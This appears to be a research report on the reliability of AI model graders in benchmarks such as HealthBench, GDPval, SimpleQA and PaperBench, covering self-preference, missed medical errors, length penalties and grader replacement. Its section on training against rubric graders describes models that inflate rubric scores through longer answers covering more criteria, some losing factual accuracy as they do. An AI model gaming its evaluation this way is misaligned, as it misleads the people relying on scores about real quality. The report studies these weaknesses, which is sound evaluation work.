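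A grader's agreement with experts also tends to fall as models improve, even if the grader is neutral. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5's in 39.0%. Ignoring ties, a grader that always chose the professional's work would agree with the experts 87.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 61.0% on GPT-5. Experts also agreed with each other more on weak models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's.

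The comparison with other companies' models somewhat strengthens the case for self-preference. The gap between the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other was smallest for non-OpenAI models. If close calls were the only cause of the gap, it should also have been large for Claude Opus 4.1, the model nearest to human quality. So the grader seems to have had some extra difficulty with OpenAI's outputs.

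That difficulty could still have made the grader too harsh, or too generous for reasons unrelated to which company's model produced the work. Formatting errors were a major reason for GPT-5's losses, and before OpenAI improved the prompt, over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A grader that misses visual faults would overrate such work whichever model produced it. OpenAI's models would gain either way, so the cause makes no difference to someone reading a ranking. But the remedy for missed visual faults would be a better way of viewing files, and a grader from another company might have the same weakness.

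The GDPval paper reports only the absolute differences between the automated grader's scores (A) and the human scores (H), not their direction. OpenAI could determine the direction from scores it already has, by averaging A − H for each model.

### A proper test

The basic test needs scores from a grader and from people who don't know which model wrote what, for the same responses. It takes the grader's score minus the human score for the developer's models, and subtracts the same difference for other models:

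self-preference = (grader − human, developer's models) − (grader − human, other models)

Subtracting the second difference removes general leniency. In *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute sets up the same comparison as a statistical model. An interaction between grader and tested model represents favouritism, separately from the grader's strictness and the tested model's quality.

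The test must also adjust for the models' quality, because false passes can raise a weak model's score more than a strong one's even if the grader treats both alike. The following invented example has 1,000 criteria for each of two models.

| | Developer's model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria people marked met | 400 | 600 |
| Of these, passed by the grader | 384 (96%) | 570 (95%) |
| Criteria people marked not met | 600 | 400 |
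| Of these, passed by the grader | 108 (18%) | 40 (10%) |
| Human score | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Grader's score | 49.2% | 61.0% |
| Grader minus human | +9.2 | +1.0 |

The basic test gives 9.2 − 1.0 = 8.2 points. If the grader had made errors on the developer's model at the same rates as on the other model, it would have passed 95% of the 400 met criteria and 10% of the 600 unmet ones, for a score of 44.0%. That is 4.0 points above the human score, compared with 1.0 for the other model, so 3.0 of the 8.2 points come from the difference in quality. The remaining 5.2 points, from 44.0% to 49.2%, are the self-preference.

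Even with 2,000 human labels, the estimate in this example is imprecise. The false-pass rates differ by 8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 12, or wider if errors within a response are related. A test also needs several models from the grader's developer and several from other developers, because a difference between two models might come from a peculiarity of either one.

With more models and finer scores, a regression can adjust for response quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, predicted each grader's score from the human score, with one extra term for the grader's own responses and another for those of its family. They had nine models answer 596 prompts, and three trained people rated every response on six qualities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored their own and their families' responses higher than the human scores predicted, while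 Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but about the size of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The family term is important for OpenAI's benchmarks, where the grader usually marks its relatives. HealthBench used GPT-4.1 to grade o3, for instance.

Human scores control for quality imperfectly. If they are noisy, the regression underestimates how strongly quality affects the grader's score, and high scores that a good model deserves can look like self-preference. Two failed responses may also differ in how badly they failed. Using competitors of similar strength on the same tasks therefore helps, as Roytburg and colleagues did with equally inferior answers.

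Style is harder to deal with. Suppose a grader rewards tidy headings more than people do, and its own developer's models use more of them. Controlling for headings in the regression would remove the apparent self-preference, but those models would still score too high on the benchmark. Researchers should therefore report results without style controls, to show the effect on the ranking, and with them, to help find the cause. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that controlling for length hardly changed their estimates, but they caution that other features of style could still matter.

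### SimpleQA, PaperBench and HealthBench

SimpleQA leaves the least room for self-preference, because the grader only compares a short answer with a reference answer. Human checks found errors in about 1% to 3% of verdicts. If that holds for each developer's models, favouritism could change the gap between two models by a few percentage points at most. It would most likely come from a wrong fact that both the grader and the tested model have learned. None of the published checks compares the grader's errors across developers.

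PaperBench's criteria are narrow as well, but many of them require the grader to judge code without running it. This resembles the LiveCodeBench task where OpenAI's models were so lenient with their own code. JudgeEval includes only OpenAI models as graders, and its published results aren't broken down by who wrote the code.

In PaperBench's main results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Claude's lead shows only that any favouritism by the grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, was too small to cancel Claude's real advantage. If o3-mini gave o1 three undeserved points, for example, Claude's true lead was 10.8 points instead of 7.8. With a different agent program, o1 led by 24.4% to 16.1% under the same grader, so the order of the two models is weak evidence about whether the grader was fair.

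HealthBench has the most room for self-preference of the three, especially on the general criterion about factual errors, where the grader relies on its own medical knowledge. If the tested model has the same knowledge gaps as the grader, the grader will miss the resulting mistakes. Measuring the grader's error rate separately for each developer's models could reveal this, which OpenAI's overall agreement figure can't do.

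Without enough human labels, a cheaper check is to have another company's model grade some of the same responses. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Anthropic, which had used Claude graders for its political bias test, had GPT-5 grade responses to 250 of the prompts. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI developed. They had interpreted even-handedness differently. Disagreement between graders is therefore a reason to look at the responses, but it doesn't show which grader is biased.

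Using several companies' models as graders reduces the problem. In the experiments on IFEval, a majority vote of five models lowered self-preference without eliminating it. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses a panel for its version of GDPval. For another benchmark of office work, its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes panels of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in which one model decides each verdict. This spreads the favouritism across the three companies. If each grader marked a third of the items and gave its own developer's models three extra points, those companies' models would each gain one point and all other models would gain nothing.

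## Testing whether a grader notices false statements and rewards length

A grader can give a dangerous answer a high score even if it treats every developer's models alike and marks every criterion correctly. A rubric only adds or deducts points for what its criteria mention. If no criterion concerns a drug's dose, a response can state a hundred times the correct dose without losing points. Longer responses also have more chances to meet positive criteria, so a model can gain points by writing more.

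### Adding errors to existing answers

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether a grader notices false statements by adding one error to an answer and grading both versions with the same rubric. They used 500 HealthBench conversations, all 525 from HealthBench Professional, and 585 cases from LiveMedBench, a benchmark based on medical cases from the internet. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers.

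The researchers drew 13 types of error from published work on medical models' mistakes. They included a wrong dose, a missed contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) and an invented study. Once two models agreed that a type of error could apply to an answer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite inserted an error of that type without seeing the rubric and left the rest of the answer unchanged. A program limited the size of the edit. For example, a wrong dose could replace no more than six tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna then checked that the error was present, read naturally and could affect a patient's care.

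Twelve clinicians and medical students reviewed 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They reached this judgment in every review of a wrong dose or wrong threshold, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, but in only half the reviews of invented evidence. The reviewers saw the altered passage highlighted, so their judgments don't measure how easy the errors were to spot.

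GPT-4.1 graded HealthBench and LiveMedBench, and GPT-5.4 graded HealthBench Professional.

| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

An added error should rarely raise a score, so most of the cases in the last column are probably grading noise. If noise favours either version equally often, the real detection rate is roughly the difference between the two outer columns. That is about 20% on HealthBench and 3% on HealthBench Professional, whose rubrics averaged 2.16 criteria per question in this study, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench.

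These rates apply to single errors introduced by small edits to o3's answers. Nobody checked the original answers for mistakes, and a model's own errors may affect more of an answer than a six-token edit does. The results therefore show that serious errors can go unpenalized, but not what share of a model's real errors do.

### Failures of the rubric and failures of the grader

Two answers can tie because no criterion concerns the altered content, or because the grader misses the change even though a criterion covers it. To distinguish these cases, Farrow and colleagues had three models label which of the question-specific criteria concerned the altered content, and took the majority vote. By that vote, 66% of the altered HealthBench answers had no criterion that concerned the altered content.

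| Type of error | Original scored higher | No relevant question-specific criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 72.8% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.7% | 47% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 72% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 95% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 88% |

A physician writing a rubric for a conversation about chest pain can foresee that the answer should mention emergency care, but nobody can list every dose a model might get wrong or every study it might invent.

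Even a relevant criterion often failed to separate the two versions. Farrow and colleagues measured this with a paired AUROC, the share of comparisons in which the original scores higher, with ties counting as half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The paired AUROC was 0.61 for relevant criteria, 0.54 for HealthBench's consensus criteria and 0.51 for unrelated criteria.

Grader error doesn't explain all of the shortfall on relevant criteria. A criterion may only require the answer to name the right drug, which it still does after the dose changes. The original answer may also have already failed the criterion, so the change couldn't lower its score. To measure how much of the shortfall comes from the grader, people would have to mark the same criteria on both versions, which the study didn't include.

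A smaller experiment shows more clearly how the rubric and the grader interact. It used 490 pairs from MedHallu, each containing a correct and a false answer to a medical research question. The researchers compared a generic rubric of 12 criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, with two kinds of model-written rubric. OpenRubrics produces fairly general criteria for each question, while RubricHub names specific facts. The table shows the paired AUROC.

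| Grader | Generic rubric | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

With the generic rubric, the grader has to rely on its own medical knowledge, and GPT-4.1 did far better than the small Qwen model. When the rubric listed specific facts to check, the gap almost disappeared. On the 195 hardest pairs, removing the fact-checking criteria from RubricHub's rubrics lowered GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.66 and raised the share of ties from 4% to 39%. RubricHub had an unusual advantage here because its models had access to most of the abstract that the correct answer came from, so rubrics for ordinary health questions would probably do worse.

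HealthBench rubrics with more criteria did only slightly better. Those with 16 to 31 criteria had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for those with two to six. The extra criteria reduced ties but often broke them in favour of the altered answer.

### Three graders on the same answers

Farrow and colleagues also gave graders from three developers 2,039 pairs of HealthBench answers in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had inserted errors. GLM 5.2 comes from the Chinese company Zhipu.

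| Grader | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 59.9% | 9.3% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 51.6% | 8.6% | 0.66 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40.9% | 42.0% | 17.2% | 0.62 |
| Majority of the three | 33.8% | 59.9% | 6.2% | 0.64 |

A tie was the most common outcome for every grader. All three agreed on only 37.7% of pairs, exactly two agreed on 53.6%, and all three differed on 8.8%.

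This makes the graders look more different than they are. On individual criteria, any two of them agreed 85% to 90% of the time. But two answers normally tie only if the grader gives both the same verdict on every criterion. With 11 criteria, that takes 22 verdicts, and if 1% of them are wrong at random, about a fifth of true ties will become a win for one answer. Even with the same grader, GPT-4.1, the outcome changed for 13.1% of pairs when the researchers repeated the grading of the main HealthBench set on another day.

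All three graders were close to chance at detecting wrong thresholds, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55, which suggests that the rubrics lacked criteria for them. When an answer contained an additional, unsupported diagnosis, GPT-4.1 scored 0.51 and Gemini 0.78 with the same rubrics. The rubrics were evidently adequate for detecting this error, so the failure was in GPT-4.1's grading, although this result rests on only 41 pairs.

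A majority vote among several graders can reduce noise, but it can't add a missing criterion. Here it reduced the share of altered answers that scored higher to 6.2% and left as many ties as GPT-4.1 alone.

### Looking for the errors directly

One possible remedy is to add criteria for common types of error. Farrow and colleagues wrote one criterion, worth −7 points, for each of their 13 error types and applied them to the altered HealthBench answers. GPT-4.1 flagged 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but only 30.8% of the wrong doses and 16.7% of the wrong thresholds.

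The figure for invented evidence is misleading. When the researchers replaced the invented studies with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still flagged 29 of 30 answers. It also flagged 8 of 10 answers that cited older real studies. It seems to have penalised citations it didn't recognise, so a model graded this way could lose points for citing genuine research.

Small changes in a criterion's wording also affected the grading. In early trials, GPT-4.1 marked the criterion about omissions as met even when it wrote in its explanation that nothing was missing. The researchers reworded the criterion to specify a missing "critical management step, instruction or safeguard". GPT-4.1 then stopped flagging the originals but caught only 2.2% of the real omissions.

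The other remedy was a web search. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims and looked for evidence on each one. On 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, it flagged the added error in about 78% of cases, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, but until someone checks them, it is unclear whether the method finds errors or just flags a lot of claims.

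*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* uses a stricter scoring rule, which gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, even if it meets other criteria. The rule only works if the grader notices such errors, and a good answer loses all its points if the grader wrongly flags one.

### HealthBench Professional's length adjustment

Long answers make both weaknesses worse. Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics caught errors somewhat less often in longer answers, though the correlation was weak (−0.16). They also cite Sharma's 2026 study, *RubricRobustness*, which found that HealthBench scores change a lot when a sentence is negated but much less when irrelevant text is added. This suggests that long answers score well mainly because they cover more criteria, rather than because graders reward length itself.

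HealthBench Professional corrects for length with a fixed rate. The KMed team at NAVER (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, gives the rate as 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ per character on a scale from 0 to 1. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, give the same figure and cite OpenAI's appendix. On a scale from 0 to 100, the formula is

adjusted score = raw score − 0.00294 × (characters − 2,000)

An answer therefore loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. A 4,000-character answer with a raw score of 60 loses 5.9 points and scores 54.1. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points, so a 1,000-character answer with the same raw score would get 62.9. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) states that the adjustment applies to each answer before averaging.

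The rate comes from comparing scores and lengths when models write more or less verbosely. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* used a similar method and found that scores rose 5.8 points per 1,000 characters, about twice HealthBench Professional's 2.9. The right correction evidently depends on the questions and rubrics, so a rate from one benchmark may not suit another.

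The adjustment removes the average advantage of writing more, but it penalizes useful text and padding equally. A 100-character safety warning lowers the score by 0.3 points, as does a false statement of the same length that no criterion mentions. HealthBench Professional includes writing tasks, and some clinical documents have to be long, but a complete 5,000-character document would lose 8.8 points. This penalty affects rankings less if every model needs about the same length for the task. A 200-character refusal that meets no criteria would gain 5.3 points.

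The penalty is also small compared with the value of a criterion. If a rubric has two positive criteria of equal weight, meeting one of them is worth 50 points, as much as the penalty for 17,000 extra characters. Adding a 500-character passage raises the expected score if it has more than a 3% chance of meeting another criterion. A model can therefore still gain by covering more criteria that the rubric might contain.

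Developers can also design systems with the penalty in mind. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system, which uses several AI agents to answer clinical questions, has a final step that targets 2,000 to 3,000 characters, with a maximum of 4,000. Shortening answers this way helps if it removes repetition, but not if it removes a caveat that the rubric leaves out.

InclusionMed's results suggest that length may affect comparisons between current models. Without a length adjustment, Claude Opus 5.5 met a larger weighted share of the criteria than GPT-6 Astra on completeness (84.2% against 73.9%), on whether advice was clinically actionable (86.2% against 75.7%) and on medical accuracy (77.4% against 75.6%). GPT-6 Astra led in the other five categories, by at most 4.7 points. But on length-adjusted scores, GPT-6 Astra led in all six named medical specialties. These scores are calculated differently from the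 weighted shares, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of this lead comes from the adjustment.

### Training a model against a rubric grader

These weaknesses matter more when developers use rubric scores to train a model, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. The KMed team tested this while developing KMed-31B, a medical model based on Google's open model Gemma 4. During training, a Gemma grader scored the model's answers against rubrics that another model had written.

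The team compared two ways of turning a rubric into a training reward. In the first, the grader marked each criterion separately and the program added up the weights, much as HealthBench does. In the second, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer one overall rating. The table shows the results after 200 training steps, with GPT-5-mini as the grader for both benchmarks. HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations.

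| Training reward | HealthBench Hard, raw | HealthBench Hard, adjusted | HealthBench Professional, raw | HealthBench Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate criteria | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| One overall rating | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

Marking criteria separately gave a higher raw score but a lower adjusted score than an overall rating did on both benchmarks. The formula implies that answers on HealthBench Professional averaged about 10,100 characters with separate criteria and 5,600 with an overall rating, which fits the team's finding that separate marking made answers about twice as long. By the end of training, answers met 89.6% of the positive criteria in the training rubrics with separate marking, compared with 72.9% with an overall rating.

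The team's explanation is that marking criteria separately rewards an answer for every additional criterion it meets, while an overall rating stops rising once the grader considers the answer good enough. The team chose the overall rating. The results don't prove that the shorter answers were better for patients, because the adjustment lowers the scores of long answers whatever they contain. Physicians would have to compare the answers to establish that. The very low adjusted score on HealthBench Hard is especially hard to interpret because OpenAI defined the adjustment for HealthBench Professional.

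The finished model has the same problem to a lesser degree. KMed-31B scored 51.5 on HealthBench Hard before adjusting for length, the highest in the team's comparison and ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 42.3, but the team reports that the order changes after the adjustment. Training the version that answers without reasoning first raised its completeness score from 21.4 to 45.8 and its accuracy score from 34.9 to 44.0, but lowered its communication quality score from 73.0 to 69.8.

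Training with rubrics can also raise a model's rubric scores while making its answers less accurate. *KMed-31B Technical Report* cites ConRub-Med, a project that used rubrics to train Qwen3-32B. The model's HealthBench Hard score rose from 9.5 to 33.2, but its accuracy on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical exam questions, fell from 22.4% to 17.6%. Farrow and colleagues cite research by Mahmoud and colleagues in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less factual. This is likely when rubrics list what an answer should include but don't cover most of the false statements it might add.

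KMed-31B avoided a similar loss on exam questions. The team trained separate models for exam questions, diagnosis and health conversations, then combined what they had learned in one model. Its scores on four multiple-choice medical tests were each at most 0.2 points below the original Gemma model's. Those tests would reveal a loss of medical knowledge, but they don't measure whether the model makes more false statements in long answers.

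## Replacing a grader and comparing scores across versions

Two scores on the same benchmark can come from different graders because developers withdraw old models, newer ones may be cheaper or more capable, and outside researchers use whichever model suits them. A change of grader can change a score even if the tested model's answers stay the same. Researchers can measure this effect by grading the same responses with both graders and comparing the scores and ranks.

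### How graders come to differ under one name

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o mini by default, although its maintainers call that model outdated. They tested three small models against OpenAI's set of physician verdicts, found no statistically significant difference in agreement, and kept the default.

SimpleQA has also had several graders. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) kept OpenAI's grading prompt but ran it with GPT-5-mini. They counted a response as not attempted if the grader failed to return a valid label, which also slightly changed the scoring rule.

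| Benchmark | Who ran it | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | OpenAI | GPT-4.1 |
| HealthBench | Inspect Evals | GPT-4o mini by default |
| HealthBench, Japanese adaptation | Hisada and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B with a translated prompt |
| HealthBench Professional | Farrow and colleagues | GPT-5.4 |
| HealthBench Professional | The KMed team | GPT-5-mini |
| SimpleQA | OpenAI | An unspecified version of ChatGPT |
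| SimpleQA | Inspect Evals | GPT-4o |
| SimpleQA | Tao and colleagues | GPT-5-mini |
| SimpleQA Verified | Haas and colleagues | GPT-4.1 with a revised prompt |
| PaperBench | OpenAI | o3-mini |
| PaperBench | Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.4 |

Other benchmarks have also adapted grading prompts. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adapted SimpleQA's prompt for questions on which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, and used GPT-4o mini as the grader. Two authors labelled 100 answers, and the grader matched their agreed labels on 98. A new combination of prompt, grader and questions needs a check like this because OpenAI checked a different combination.

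Until July 2025, OpenAI published results for its models in one table in the *simple-evals* repository. It then stopped updating the table, so newer models are missing. The SimpleQA scores in the table range from 7.6% for o1-mini to 62.5% for GPT-4.5. The page with the table doesn't name the grader, so anyone who adds a newer model's score has to find out separately whether the same grader produced it.

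The same problem affects HealthBench. A chart from OpenAI compares its open gpt-oss models with older models on the full benchmark, HealthBench Hard and the consensus criteria, but does not identify the grader.

Some of the original graders were still in use in 2026. Farrow and colleagues graded with GPT-4.1 that year, and Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, used GPT-4o mini to grade answers they collected between March and May. But providers can withdraw model versions. When the maintainers of Inspect Evals tried to reproduce OpenAI's HealthBench results in February 2026, they had to use a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google had already withdrawn the one OpenAI had tested.

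### Regrading with similar graders

The smallest reported shifts come from *Health-SCORE*, by Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026). They condensed HealthBench's rubrics into 29 general criteria and added the relevant ones to a model's prompt to improve its answers. To test whether the improvement depended on the grader, they had both GPT-4.1 and o3 mark the same GPT-5 responses to HealthBench's health data tasks, such as writing clinical notes, against the original rubrics.

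| Type of criterion | Ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 | Ordinary prompt, o3 | Added criteria, GPT-4.1 | Added criteria, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.4% | 65.0% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Context awareness | 22.5% | 22.3% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Instruction following | 73.7% | 74.6% | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| Completeness | 57.3% | 56.5% | 59.3% | 59.1% |
| Communication quality | 54.2% | 54.2% | 65.2% | 66.4% |

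No score moved by more than 1.2 points, and the added criteria helped in every row with either grader. The improvement changed most for communication quality, by 1.1 points.

This is a favourable case because OpenAI developed both graders and the tested model, so the comparison would not reveal a preference that the graders share. The study also compares two prompts for one model, while a leaderboard compares different models, whose answers may differ much more in style and kinds of mistakes. Yang and colleagues had no physician verdicts on these responses, so the result shows that the graders are consistent with each other but does not show that either is right.

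### Graders that agree with each other but not with physicians

*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of real online consultations in China, including the patients' own photos and test results. Three model graders from different developers and a panel of physicians marked Claude Opus 4.7's responses to 200 cases, using the same 1,797 criteria.

| Marked by | Score | Agreement with physicians (AC1) |
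|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 59.5% | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.7% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 49.3% | 0.81 |

The three graders' scores were within 3.4 points of each other, but the physicians' score was 6.8 to 10.1 points higher than theirs. The graders also agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the physicians. Agreement between the graders, measured by AC1, was 0.87 to 0.89. Like kappa, AC1 corrects for chance agreement, but it is less sensitive to rare verdicts.

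Replacing one of these graders with another would therefore have changed the score only a little, and would not have revealed that all three were stricter than physicians. Most of the gap between the graders and physicians came from positive criteria, where physicians gave credit more readily. For GPT-5, agreement with physicians was 0.77 on positive criteria and 0.92 on negative ones.

Even small differences between graders can matter when two scores are close. On another 200 cases, Zhou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.7 with the replies physicians had originally sent to patients. Claude scored 50.7% and the physicians 50.3%, a gap about a tenth of the spread between the three graders. Only one model's responses went to all three graders, so the study can't show whether a different grader would change the order.

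### Equal agreement, different scores

Macro F1 does not measure how generous a grader is. For six of the nine graders that Hisada and colleagues tested, the table shows the average difference between the grader's score for a conversation and the score from the study's final labels.

| Grader | Macro F1 | Score compared with final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | −4.6 points |
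| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −8.7 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | −14.1 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.825 | −8.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −21.9 points |

Qwen without reasoning and Gemini differ by only 0.005 in macro F1, but by 9.5 points in the scores they give. This can happen because false passes and false fails offset each other in a score, but both reduce agreement with people. Two graders can therefore agree with people about equally well and still not be interchangeable.

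A difference this large doesn't always affect a comparison. Hisada and colleagues used Qwen as the grader to measure how much models' scores rose when they replaced a plain translation of HealthBench with their Japanese adaptation. They repeated the measurement on nine models with Gemini as the grader. The average rise was 3.5 points with one grader and 3.6 with the other, because a grader that is equally strict with both versions lowers both scores by about the same amount.

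Some of the disagreement between two graders is noise. Qwen and Gemini disagreed on 14.0% of criteria, but 7.3% of Qwen's own verdicts changed when it graded the same responses a second time against criteria with the same wording and points.

### An outdated grader that narrows the gaps

Inspect Evals lists its own HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4o mini, next to OpenAI's. The first two models in the table answered all 5,000 conversations, and the others answered 250.

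| Model | OpenAI's score | Score with GPT-4o mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 22 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 | 38.7 | +3.7 |
| o1 | 42 | 39.8 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 46.6 | −5.4 |
| o3 | 60 | 50.5 | −9.5 |

The models wrote new responses instead of having their old ones regraded, and scores from 250 conversations have a standard error of about 2 points. Even so, the weakest model gained, the strongest lost the most, and the gap between them shrank from 44 points to 28.5, as the error formula predicts for a less accurate grader. The order of the six models stayed the same.

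On HealthBench Hard, the order did change. In OpenAI's figures, o1 scored 8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2%, but with GPT-4o mini as the grader, Claude scored 20.5% and o1 scored 18.0%. Claude's 2.5-point lead is within random error, but the 8.5-point swing is too large for the choice of conversations alone to explain. The grader is a likely cause, since both models' scores rose steeply. Regrading OpenAI's original responses would show whether it was.

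### Whether newer graders match people better

Newer models are better graders on some tasks. In OpenAI's test for PaperBench, o1 and o3-mini agreed with human labels much better than GPT-4o did. GPT-5 was also far better than GPT-4o at following a reference answer that contradicts what the model has learned.

There is no comparable evidence of progress for medical rubrics. OpenAI's validation of GPT-4.1 was fairly demanding in one respect, because it compared the grader with physicians separately on each of HealthBench's seven themes. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the average physician in five themes and ranked in the top half of physicians in six. A replacement grader would have to do at least as well on the same verdicts.

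Recent models don't clearly do so. GPT-6.1-Sol came last in the Japanese comparison, behind an open model small enough to run on one graphics card, and letting that small model reason first made it less accurate. Hisada and colleagues also tested graders in English on 52 of their conversations for which OpenAI had released physician verdicts. The graders reached a macro F1 of 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 between physicians. On OpenAI's full set, GPT-4.1 had slightly exceeded the agreement between physicians. The English test covers only 412 cases, though, and has no result for GPT-4.1.

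*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) provides a second comparison, using a panel of three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, mostly at their lowest reasoning settings. With OpenAI's official grading prompt, the panel's majority verdict had a macro F1 of 0.619 on a sample of HealthBench cases. GPT-4.1's 0.709 comes from a harder test, which includes cases on which physicians were evenly split. Han and Kim excluded those cases. On the criterion about factual errors, excluding them raises GPT-4.1's macro F1 from 0.62 to 0.70. The newer panel therefore seems to match physicians no better than GPT-4.1, and possibly less well, although the samples and settings differ.

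The prompt had a large effect. When the same panel received only the criterion and a request for a verdict, its macro F1 was 0.681, 0.062 higher than with the official prompt (95% interval 0.035 to 0.088). This result was exploratory, but the difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst graders in the Japanese study. Someone who changes the grader and the prompt at the same time can't tell which change affected the score.

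### Clearer rubrics and agreement between graders

Two graders may disagree because of how the rubric is worded. Han and Kim tested whether clearer wording would help. They had the five graders mark a set of items, identified the parts of each rubric on which the graders disagreed most, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rewrite those parts using the graders' explanations but no human labels. As a control, Claude also rewrote an equal number of the remaining parts of each rubric, chosen at random.

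On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, agreement between the graders rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. With the control edits, agreement was 0.572. But the graders' correlation with the experts barely changed, from 0.501 to 0.494, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.037 to 0.021.

On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. Alpha went from 0.375 to 0.362 and macro F1 from 0.681 to 0.659, and neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The procedure rewrote only five of the 34 consensus criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the test cases, so this is weak evidence about whether clearer criteria could help there.

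A likely explanation for the SummEval result is that an unclear sentence has several possible readings. The rewriting model picks one and the graders all follow it, but the experts may have meant another. Close agreement between the old and new graders therefore doesn't show that either agrees with people. Disagreement between graders is still useful for finding unclear criteria, but people have to decide what those criteria mean.

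Some disagreements are simple mistakes that only the grader's explanation reveals. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a response that consisted entirely of questions asking for more information. Haiku correctly explained why the response failed the criterion, but its verdict was "met". A new grader that regularly makes this mistake will reverse the scores for an entire criterion.

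### When a gap is too small

A new grader erases a model's lead if it lowers that model's score, relative to the other model's, by at least the size of the lead. In OpenAI's chart, o3 scored 59.8% on HealthBench and gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6%, so o3 would lose its lead if its score fell by 2.2 points more than gpt-oss-120b's.

Random error alone probably doesn't explain this lead. Scaling the standard errors from Inspect Evals to 5,000 conversations gives a 95% margin of about 1.3 points for the difference between two models. On HealthBench Hard, which has 1,000 conversations, the margin is about 2.6 points. o3 led by 1.6 points there (31.6% to 30.0%), so that lead is uncertain even with the original grader.

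Whether the 2.2-point lead would hold depends on the replacement grader. Switching from GPT-4.1 to o3 changed the difference between two sets of GPT-5 responses by at most 1.1 points, which would not be enough to erase the lead. But in the study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HealthBench was 10.4 points larger with GPT-5 as the grader than with Gemma 3 27B. A lead of 2 or 3 points should therefore count as a tie until someone has regraded both models' responses. The order of o3 and o4-mini, which are 9.7 points apart, is much safer, though a poor enough grader could reverse it.

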